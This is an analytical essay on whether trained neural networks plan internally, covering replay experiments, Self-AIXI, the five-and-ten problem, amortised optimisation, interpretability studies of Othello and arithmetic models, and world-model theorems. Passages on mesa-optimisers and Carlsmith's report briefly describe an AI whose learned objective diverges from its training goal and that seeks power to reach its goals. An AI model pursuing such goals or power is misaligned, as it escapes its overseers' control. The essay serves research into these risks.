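The agents in that experiment switched at random between planning and acting. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built an agent that learns when to run a rollout. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. It has 20 seconds to collect as many rewards as possible in a small maze. It first has to find the goal, and each time it reaches the goal, it collects a reward and restarts from a random square.

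The agent can either take a real step, which lasts 400 milliseconds, or run a rollout of up to eight imagined steps, which lasts 120 milliseconds. It samples the imagined steps from its own policy, and a learned world model predicts where they lead. The network then receives the list of imagined steps and a signal for whether they reached the goal. The design doesn't specify when to run rollouts, but after training they made up about 30% of the agent's choices.

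Jensen and colleagues tested whether the rollouts affected behaviour by forcing the agent to perform a set number of them before a trial. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the shorter its route to the goal. The improvement was much weaker when they erased the results and left only the extra processing time. They also compared a successful and an unsuccessful rollout from the same maze, location and hidden state. The agent was more likely to take the first imagined step after the successful rollout and less likely after the unsuccessful one, which is direct evidence that the predicted result influences the choice.

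A rollout here predicts what the agent would do under its current policy, and the result then changes that policy, so the prediction can be out of date as soon as the agent uses it. The next rollout samples from the revised policy. Repeating this process resembles a gradual search for a fixed point, although the agent is not guaranteed to find one. Jensen and colleagues think this repeated revision explains most of the benefit of several rollouts in a row, but they did not test whether the agent also remembers and compares the rollouts.

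They then gave similar mazes to 94 people, who tended to think for longer in situations where the agent was more likely to run a rollout (correlation 0.186). Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal alone (0.272). After accounting for distance, its correlation with the agent's tendency to plan was 0.070, which is small but above chance.

Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats that were learning a changing maze. The recordings were from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. When a rat stands still, cells there that normally respond to particular places sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path. These replays avoided the maze's current walls and passed through the goal more often than chance. If a replay reached the goal, the rat was more likely to set off in the direction of the replay's first step. This pattern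 was absent when the rat didn't know where the reward was.

The rat may have already settled on a route, and the replay may merely have reflected this. Later replays in a series reached the goal more often than the first, as they should if each replay improves the policy, but the evidence was clear only for the third replay (p = 0.009), not the second (p = 0.068). In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After feedback, replay favoured paths that people had visited less recently, which suggests that it was preserving memories. So even the brain sometimes generates paths that are not part of a plan.

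### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took self-prediction much further and used it to replace almost all of the planning. They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each one by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits experience so far, and searches exhaustively for the best course of action. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, keeps this mixture of environments, called ξ, and adds a mixture of policies that it might itself be following:

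ζ(a|h) = Σ ω(π|h) · π(a|h)

The weight ω(π|h) of a policy π goes up when π gave a high probability to the actions the agent took in history h. At each step, Self-AIXI chooses the action that has the highest value if ξ describes the world and the agent behaves as ζ predicts from then on. It doesn't search for the best later actions.

In the example with A and B, suppose ζ gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent will later take the 10. B's estimated value is then 7.6, so the agent chooses B. At the later choice it takes the 10 for certain, since it again picks the better option. This is better than the predicted 7.6, and training ζ on the agent's choice raises the probability it gives to the 10, so B's estimated value is higher next time. Catt and colleagues see the same process in MuZero, which learns to imitate its own search.

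Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run if two conditions hold. First, the policies in the mixture must include Self-AIXI itself. Second, the actions the agent doesn't take must not lead to situations where it would fall much further short of optimal behaviour than it does on its usual path. They conjectured that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

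The example also shows how the condition can fail. If ζ starts at one half, B looks worth 6, so the agent picks A. It never reaches the later choice, so it never sees itself take the 10 and has no reason to revise ζ. It could go on losing 3 every time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a version of this trap exists for Self-AIXI. It also proves that looking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't remove the trap, because for any such number there is an environment in which a pessimistic self-model keeps the agent from behaving optimally. The proof relies on a prior chosen to cause this failure, so it disproves the general assumption but doesn't show that the trap is common.

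*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls the original assumptions unjustified, and repairs the proof by making the agent choose at random with a small probability. The agent then sometimes tries B and learns that it will make the later choice well. But the repaired proof guarantees only nearly optimal behaviour, and an agent that keeps acting at random is poorly suited to tasks where one wrong step can't be undone.

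*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI may also resemble ordinary human planning, because people plan future actions without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### Can a deliberator predict the choice it is making?

Self-AIXI's mixture ζ gives a probability to each action available now, as well as to later ones. Several philosophers hold that a rational agent should have no such probabilities while it deliberates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) quotes Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 remark that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

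*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) argues that someone deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her own options. Suppose she is choosing between 10 and 2. She should pay any price up to 1 for a bet that pays 1 if she takes the 10, because she can take the 10 and win. If betting rates measure degrees of belief, she must be certain that she will take the 10. But Levi also holds that something is an option for her only if she regards it as a serious possibility, so the 2 is no longer an option and she has nothing to choose between. By the same reasoning, principles of rational choice would never rule anything out, since any option they rejected would already have been excluded. Levi grants that she could have such probabilities without contradiction if she never used them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless.

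Wlodek Rabinowicz had objected that someone may be willing to take the bet together with the 10 but not on its own, especially if she doubts that she will follow through. Levi replies that she controls the whole package by assumption, and that a bet "on its own" belongs to a situation in which she isn't deliberating.

I think Hájek has a better objection. Someone can be certain that she will choose the best option and still not know which option that is. She deliberates to find out, and until she finishes, the inferior options remain possible as far as she knows. An agent that saw the answer immediately would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek adds that rational people can doubt their own rationality, and that being certain that you won't do something is different from being unable to do it.

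He also points out that the ban on probabilities would extend beyond one's own choices. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediate actions are so closely tied to the causes of those actions that she can create her own evidence about what she will do. Yang Liu and Huw Price (2018), by contrast, deny that an agent should be expected to know more about her own mind than observers do. They appeal to transparency, the idea that people answer questions about their own attitudes by considering the subject matter rather than observing themselves. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that a decision, like a prediction,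 gives a person a view of her future, but one based on reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely.

Even if Levi is right, his thesis doesn't rule out the self-model in the example, because it applies only to the choice an agent is making now. He accepts that the same proposition can describe an option in one decision and an uncertain fact in another. An agent choosing between A and B may therefore assign a probability to taking the 10 later. On Levi's view, though, it may not treat "B, then the 10" as a single option, because it can't yet make the second choice. A planner makes this mistake if it values B at 10 merely because a path to the 10 exists.

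His claim that probabilities for present options are useless is less convincing. MuZero's move probabilities predict which moves its own search will favour. They reduce the number of queries needed, but the predicted results still provide most of the reason for choosing one move over another.

### The five-and-ten problem

Deliberation goes wrong when an agent uses a prediction of its present choice to evaluate its options. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. An agent that knows its own program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take the 10, I get 10", then takes whichever bill has the higher proven payoff.

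In standard logic, a statement "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent will take the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true, even though taking the 10 would give it 10.

The agent can end up proving the statement S, "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If it finds a proof of S before any other relevant proof, it takes the 5. The first half of S is then true because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. By reasoning about its own program, the agent can therefore prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove S, so the agent can prove S with no evidence against the 10.

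The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. If it assigns zero probability to taking the 10, it can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the 10, because the calculation divides by zero. A small positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose the agent thinks it would take the 10 only if it malfunctioned, and that a malfunction would make it lose the money 70% of the time. It then values the 10 at 3 and takes the 5.

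MuZero avoids the problem because its simulator takes the action as an input. The planner can simulate any legal move, including one it will never make, and the predicted result doesn't depend on how likely the move is. People do this easily too. Hájek's diner, who is choosing between red and white wine, can work out what a glass of petrol would do to her while being certain that she won't drink it. A planner can therefore use a self-model to predict its later choices, provided that it leaves the first action open and simulates what would follow from each alternative.

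A network that learns to predict its own actions and their results together has no such separation built in. If its training data contain only a few cases of taking the 10, and something else went wrong in most of them, it may learn to expect a bad result from taking the 10.

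## Planning at the moment of choice versus a stored response

A network's good move can come from planning that finished before the game began. In Labiosa and Hanna's last experiment, the agent first solved its puzzles by planning and later solved them with responses copied from those plans. Someone who watched only how the boxes in the puzzles moved might not have noticed the change. This suggests the main alternative to the planner and simulator reading, which is that training did the optimising and the finished network only returns the result.

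### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the two possibilities in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out a response when it meets a situation. Tree search is the standard example, since it builds a new tree for every move. An amortised optimiser learns from situations paired with good solutions and generalises from them to new situations.

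A direct optimiser computes

a* = argmax U(s,a)

afresh in every state s, where U(s,a) is its estimate of how well action a will turn out. For an amortised optimiser, training solves a different problem in advance:

φ* = argmin Σ L(f(sᵢ; φ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the example situations and their solutions, φ stands for the network's weights, and L measures how far the network's answer f is from the solution. In a new state s, the agent just computes f(s; φ*). (These equations are close to the ones a commenter suggested as a clearer version of Millidge's own.)

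"Amortised" means that one large computation is spread over many uses. If a planner runs 800 simulations per move, as MuZero does in board games, solving a million positions for a network to learn from takes 800 million simulations. If the network then answers with about as much compute as one simulation, it saves 799 simulations on every move. After about a million moves, it has saved as much compute as the planner used, not counting the compute used to train the network.

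Another commenter gives an example from language models. Developers with a reward model, which is a network that scores answers, can generate a hundred answers to every question and keep the highest-scoring one. This is direct optimisation. Or they can use the scores to train the language model until its first answer usually scores well, which is amortised optimisation.

Millidge's distinction doesn't exactly match Sourbut's distinction between deliberation and reaction. Millidge counts Q-learning as amortised, but a Q-learning agent deliberates in Sourbut's sense.

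Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ most in unfamiliar situations. Given enough time, a chess program that searches can find a move it has never played before. An amortised player depends on how well its network generalises, and unlimited training on a fixed collection of games would only make it a perfect model of that collection, including its mistakes. One commenter objects that the collection needn't be fixed. A reinforcement learning agent with more computing power will mostly use it to play more games, so the solutions that a direct optimiser would find can end up in the agent's training data.

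Like "model-free", the word "amortised" describes how a network was trained, and a network trained to reproduce solutions might still run its own search on each problem. Millidge accepts this but thinks current architectures make it difficult, because search needs many repeated steps and each run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers. He thinks a search could also form across several runs of a language model, with the tokens it writes carrying the intermediate results. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the range of possible networks without loops is very large. Sourbut, like Millidge, thinks repetition matters. He says meaningful deliberation probably needs some form of it, such as chain of thought, except perhaps in extremely deep networks.

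Sourbut also asked when direct planning is feasible, since no computer could evaluate every strategy in Go. He suggested that the options must differ enough in their consequences to be worth comparing, and that a planner must be able to propose both long and short steps. Millidge added that planning is easier when a player can dismiss a line of play without following it to the end. Long plans also go wrong quickly in an unpredictable world because small prediction errors grow, so engineers usually have planners replan after every step.

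### Three readings of "it plans"

People who say that a network plans may be making any of three claims. The weakest, the as-if claim, is only that the agent behaves as if it planned. The informational claim is that its policy holds enough information to rebuild a world model. The mechanistic claim is that the network runs a planner on a simulator.

Behaviour is the right evidence for the as-if reading, but describing a system as a planner is useful only if the description predicts behaviour in new cases. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that even a bottle cap can be described as pursuing an objective, one that gives a score of 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else. Because that objective fits any behaviour, it predicts nothing about what the cap will do. With a planner description,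 by contrast, an observer might move the marked squares in a Sokoban puzzle, work out what a planner would do, and find that the network does it.

For the informational reading, researchers need a procedure that recovers predictions from the agent's choices, and they need to check those predictions against the world. In the earlier choice between A and B, an agent that switches to A once A pays more than 6 is treating B's chance of success as 0.6. The observer calculates that number, and the agent may have no internal variable that corresponds to it. (There is a theorem about when competent behaviour guarantees that this kind of recovery is possible.)

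The mechanistic reading needs evidence from inside the network, namely rejected options with predicted results that change the choice when researchers edit them.

### A giant lookup table

A Sokoban player could choose its moves from a table that lists a good move for every possible board. The idea comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list of all sensible conversations of a certain length. He used it to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because how the behaviour is produced also matters.

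The as-if reading fits the table as well as it fits any planner. If someone moves the marked squares, the table has an entry for the new board too. The informational reading may also fit. When a box stands between the player and a marked square, the entry is to push, unless a wall is behind the box. An observer who compared the entries for enough boards could work out much of how pushing works. But the mechanistic reading is false, because looking up an entry doesn't involve considering alternatives or predicting outcomes, even if whoever filled in the table planned every move.

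No behavioural test can establish the mechanistic reading by itself, since a large enough table could contain the right response to every case in the test. In practice, though, the table would have to be impossibly large. A six-by-six room with four boxes, four marked squares and no inner walls has about 111 billion arrangements, and allowing inner walls adds vastly more. A network that plays well on boards it has never seen can't have a stored answer for each one, so it must use something more compact, which could be a search or a set of rules that each cover many boards.

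### A policy network with its search switched off

AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with a network that suggests moves. With the search switched off, the network can still play by choosing each move in a single pass. Ben Garfinkel and Joe Carlsmith disagreed about what to call this in an online exchange about Carlsmith's report on risks from AI.

Garfinkel thought AlphaGo's network alone doesn't plan in any strict sense. A chess player can run through several lines of play in her head, reject the move that first seemed obvious, and keep improving her choice without learning from any new games. AlphaGo with search can similarly improve its choice if its operators let it search for longer, but the network alone gives the same answer however long anyone waits. Garfinkel allowed that a single pass might carry out something like tree search, which would be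 planning in a looser sense, but he thought this would take a huge number of layers, far more than the eight he had in mind.

Another participant replied that a network might not need a huge number of layers, because search provides much of its benefit after a few positions and a network can apply the same layers repeatedly. A third thought that larger networks with more training would eventually run simulations, because the simplest circuit that scores highly would run them. Garfinkel doubted this.

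Carlsmith proposed two conditions for planning: something like simulation takes place, and the output depends on it in the right way. He called this "Joe-planning". He understood Garfinkel to also require that the agent's overall policy improve as a result, and called this "Ben-planning". His test was to give an agent a problem, let it simulate and answer, and then give it the same problem again. A Ben-planner could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time, while a Joe-planner need not improve.

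This test differs slightly from what Garfinkel described. A program that discards its search tree after every move, and whose weights stay fixed, does no better on the second attempt. But it chooses better if it has longer to search, which is the property Garfinkel described. Improving with more search time and improving on later attempts are therefore separate requirements. Carlsmith said that being able to increase an agent's search depth with a simple setting was worrying but largely independent of his distinction.

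Carlsmith was interested mainly in Joe-planning because an agent that models the consequences of its actions could notice that gaining power would help it reach its goals. In his view, Ben-planning adds another danger because an agent's policy could change without new data.

Joe-planning is enough for the mechanistic reading. A program that always looks exactly two moves ahead runs a planner on a simulator, even though extra time doesn't help it. Extra time may also help a network that isn't planning, for example by letting it finish locating the boxes. Improvement with extra time is therefore useful evidence of planning, but researchers still need to find out what the network did with that time.

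Turning off AlphaGo's search removes only the planner that people wrote, so it can't show whether training produced another one inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that the chess network Leela internally represents future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions. It is therefore an open question whether policy networks in general contain learned planners.

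### Networks that combine many local rules

A network can also combine many small rules, each of which covers some cases and may sometimes be wrong. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics. It is more compact than a table, and it can produce an answer without comparing options.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, four researchers looked for such rules in an eight-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello. In Othello, players flip their opponent's pieces by trapping a line of them between two of their own. The network reads the moves so far and predicts which moves are legal. Earlier work had found that linear probes can recover the board from its activations, and that editing the activations to represent a different board makes the network predict the legal moves for that board. This is good evidence that the network tracks the state of the game,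 and the researchers wanted to know how it does so.

The network learned rules that apply to small parts of the board. Under one rule, when someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the result. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal moves early in the game.

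Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. In the last layer, switching them off raised the matching move's probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

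Commenters questioned whether heuristics and algorithms are alternatives. One gave the example of a circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of parallel steps. Each part performs a simple logical operation, and someone who inspected the parts individually would find no algorithm, but the whole circuit adds correctly. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description can generate all the rules. If it can, the rules may be one algorithm carried out in parallel.

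Another commenter pointed out that the obvious way to reconstruct an Othello board takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. Approximate rules might be close to the best solution available to it. If so, the finding may not apply to networks that have more layers or can repeat steps.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found similar rules in four language models that solved problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find the parts of the model that matter, which accounted for 96% of its performance. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to produce the answers.

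Many of these neurons respond to a pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. If another favoured answers ending in 8, and a third favoured answers between 140 and 165, only 158 would fit all three, though no neuron would have carried out the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the matching problems by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

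The heuristics also fail differently from a textbook algorithm. On average, more heuristic neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training history is public, the same mechanism explained most of the model's arithmetic from the point when it first became good at it, so the mechanism didn't replace an earlier algorithm.

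Nikankin and colleagues chose the heuristic types by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so they may have imposed some of the structure they found. The models also process numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. Newer models, or models that process one digit at a time, may work differently.

Neither study is direct evidence against planning. The Othello network only had to identify legal moves, so it did not need to search for good ones, and subtraction involves no choice between courses of action. The studies do show that systematic behaviour can come from many partial rules. This applies to simulators as much as to policies. In another network, a set of local rules that tracks an Othello board could predict the result of a move, and a planner could query it. Finding heuristics in a network is therefore not enough to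 reject the mechanistic reading.

### Internal search as a definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on its behaviour, so a table that learns each output separately never qualifies. A trained network that meets the definition is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a safety problem because the network's objective may differ from the one people used to train it.

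They also offer a simple model of when training will produce such a network. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits and the agent will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Building a search that supplies x bits in every situation costs f(x), and whatever remains goes into stored responses, shared equally among the N situations. The best amount of search is

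x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 5, and each situation gets 97.5 bits from stored responses and 5 from search. With 40 kinds, the best choice is x = 20, and each situation gets 15 bits from stored responses and 20 from search. Search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, because the agent can use all of its search in each situation.

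Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs a completely different policy. "Don't push a box into an unmarked corner" is good advice on nearly every Sokoban board, so a system can learn the rule once in training and reuse it across boards. The argument for search gets weaker as a task allows more such rules.

Other features of training could favour either planning or stored responses. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. But if training penalises slow answers, it favours responses worked out in advance. Training also works by small improvements, so it may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

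In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects to the definition itself. He separates selection, in which a process tries out many options and outputs one, from control, in which a system such as a thermostat gets only one path through the world and must steer as it goes. A guided missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but if it steers by a formula instead of a search, it is not an optimiser under the definition. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like before they begin to search, and that a powerful controller could cause serious harm without any explicit planning. A chess program belongs in both categories, since it uses selection to choose each move but has only one chance to play the game.

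This is an objection to using internal search as the test for dangerous or goal-directed systems. It is less of a problem for a definition of planning, since a missile that follows a formula doesn't compare options. But the definition is too broad to define planning, because it doesn't require a simulator. A network that scored four moves with a learned rule and chose the highest-scoring one might count as an optimiser without predicting what any of the moves would lead to. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of "optimiser", and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that concern them.

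### Stored proposals with a little search

Most successful planning programs, including AlphaGo, use both direct and amortised optimisation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post, therefore treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Millidge expects advanced AI to use a mixture, mainly amortised. He thinks people use a mixture too, because they respond almost automatically when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but can plan when a task is new and important enough.

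A trained network might combine planning and stored responses in a single pass. Its early layers could propose two or three plausible moves from stored knowledge, its middle layers could predict some of the consequences of each, and its later layers could choose between them. Such a network would satisfy the mechanistic reading of planning, although most of its skill might come from the quality of the proposals.

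An experiment could test whether this network returns a stored response, considers every option, or searches among a few stored proposals. Suppose that on some Sokoban board the network nearly always pushes left, occasionally pushes up, and never steps down, although stepping down is legal. Researchers could look in its activations for the predicted result of each move, then edit one prediction so that the move appears to solve the puzzle. If the network only returns a stored response, there is no prediction to edit. If it considers every option, editing the predicted result of any move, including the step down, makes it choose that move. If it searches among a few stored proposals, the edit works for left and up, but there is no prediction for the step down.

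A negative result would be weak evidence, as with any failed probe. Researchers would also need to test both familiar and unfamiliar boards, because a network that behaves as Millidge says people do would compare moves on an unfamiliar board but give a stored response on a familiar one.

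## Whether competent behaviour implies an internal world model

Editing a predicted result to see whether the choice changes requires access to a network's activations and answers the question for only that network. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that no agent can do well at enough different tasks unless it has learned how its environment works. If they are right, the informational reading follows from competent behaviour alone.

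The forerunner of this work is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, and that it counts this policy as the model. But a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, and nobody could learn anything about the environment from it. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that a competent agent's choices contain the environment's actual transition probabilities.

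### The premises

Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) never change, and the agent always sees the full state. The environment must also be "communicating", meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. This excludes Sokoban without a restart button, because a box pushed into a corner stays there.

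The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. A goal consists of conditions on the state and action, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions the agent must meet in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

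The last premise is competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy succeeds 40% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 36% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's training or architecture.

Given these premises, an observer who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

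|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

### How a first action reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can pull a worn lever that opens a gate with probability 0.3, after which the gate closes again. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. The robot succeeds if it first steps left and the gate then opens on at most k of its next ten pulls, or if it first steps right and the gate then opens on more than k of them.

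The robot has to commit itself with its first step, before it has pulled the lever. After that it only needs to keep returning to the lever, which it can always do because the environment is communicating and the goal has no deadline. Its chance of success therefore depends only on the gate:

| k | Gate opens at most k times | Gate opens more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
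| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect robot steps right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more. The observer raises k from zero until the robot first steps left, then estimates P by dividing that k by the number of pulls, which gives 3/10. This works because the robot switches at the median number of openings, which is close to P times the number of pulls. Ten pulls give only a rough estimate, since the robot would switch at 3 for a gate with P = 0.3 or P = 0.34. With a hundred pulls, it would switch at 30 for the first gate and 34 for the second.

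A less competent robot may choose the worse alternative when the two are close. If δ is 0.5, it can choose an alternative only half as likely to succeed as the other. Its first step to the left could then come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, because the first step is one condition and each pull adds two (reach the lever and pull it, then see what the gate does). To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

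### What the bound allows

| P | δ | Depth n | Attempts | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 250 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |

Making the goals ten times deeper cuts the error to about a third. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. At depth 501, an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible policy must encode P about as accurately as a much more reliable agent at depth 51.

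The procedure estimates the probability of rare events poorly. When P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, or roughly twice P, so an estimate of zero is within the bound. The procedure would return zero even for a perfect agent. An event with a 1 in 100 chance has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so the agent bets that it won't happen, just as it would if the event were impossible. Its choice would change only at 69 attempts, or depth 139. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may not need to learn some rare transitions at all. These could include the accidents that a planner most needs to foresee.

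### Why agents with only immediate goals escape

For goals of depth 1, which the agent must reach at the very next step, the bound divides by zero and gives no information. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose optimally for every such goal without encoding any transition probability, so this limitation is not just a weakness of their method.

Suppose one lever opens the gate with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. An agent that wants the gate open at the next step pulls the first lever. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2, so it needs to know which lever is better but not how good either one is. The proof uses an extreme case in which the choice of action doesn't change the probability of any result. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

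A ranking is not enough for longer goals, which can require comparing the chance that the gate opens once with the chance that it fails several times in a row. For example, whether one opening is more likely than four straight failures depends on the actual value of P.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement lasting between 500 and 10,000 steps, then tried to recover each agent's model from its choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of the training lengths.

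| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least-trained agents, probably because the procedure recovers what an agent has learned, and these agents had learned a poor model. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model rather than the true probabilities, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound.

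Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the well-trained agents, and the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, because real agents also tend to be good at some tasks and very bad at others.

However, Richens and colleagues had built a world model into each agent, which the agent used to make its choices. The recovery procedure had access only to those choices, so the experiment was a fair test of the procedure, but it did not test whether an agent trained without a built-in world model acquires one.

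### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and sees the full state. When a policy is random, the observer looks at which first step is more probable. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin for its first step and then acted perfectly would do at least half as well as the best policy on every either-or goal, and the observer would learn nothing from the coin toss.

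The new bound is looser than the one for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51, compared with 0.105, and about 0.046 at depth 501, compared with 0.033.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The original goals must list every possible order of successes and failures, and 12 openings in 25 pulls can occur in about 5.2 million orders. His goals have only two alternatives, such as one opening or four failures in a row. When P is 0.3, a perfect robot chooses one opening over four failures (0.30 against 0.24), but chooses three failures over one opening (0.34 against 0.30). These two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

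The result for partial observation is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as often as necessary. Moving at random is therefore optimal after the first step. He remarks that only one fact about the environment matters for these goals, namely the transition probability that the observer wants to estimate. The goals test whether the agent can tell which of two bets is more likely to succeed, not whether it can navigate or plan.

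The extension also depends on defining goals by the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also make the result false, because moving at random might no longer be optimal.

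### Information without a planner

Cifuentes's remark makes it easy to design an agent that achieves the proof's goals without planning. For the lever, it needs a table with eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10. The entries for 0, 1 and 2 are "right" and the others are "left". After the first step, the agent moves at random. No agent could do better at these goals. Covering every transition in the 20-state environment this way would take 2,000 tables, or 22,000 entries, which is very little to store.

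An observer could use these entries to calculate rough transition probabilities for the whole environment. But like Block's conversation machine, the agent only looks up its answers. It never predicts what a pull will do, and it has no planner or separate simulator. Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

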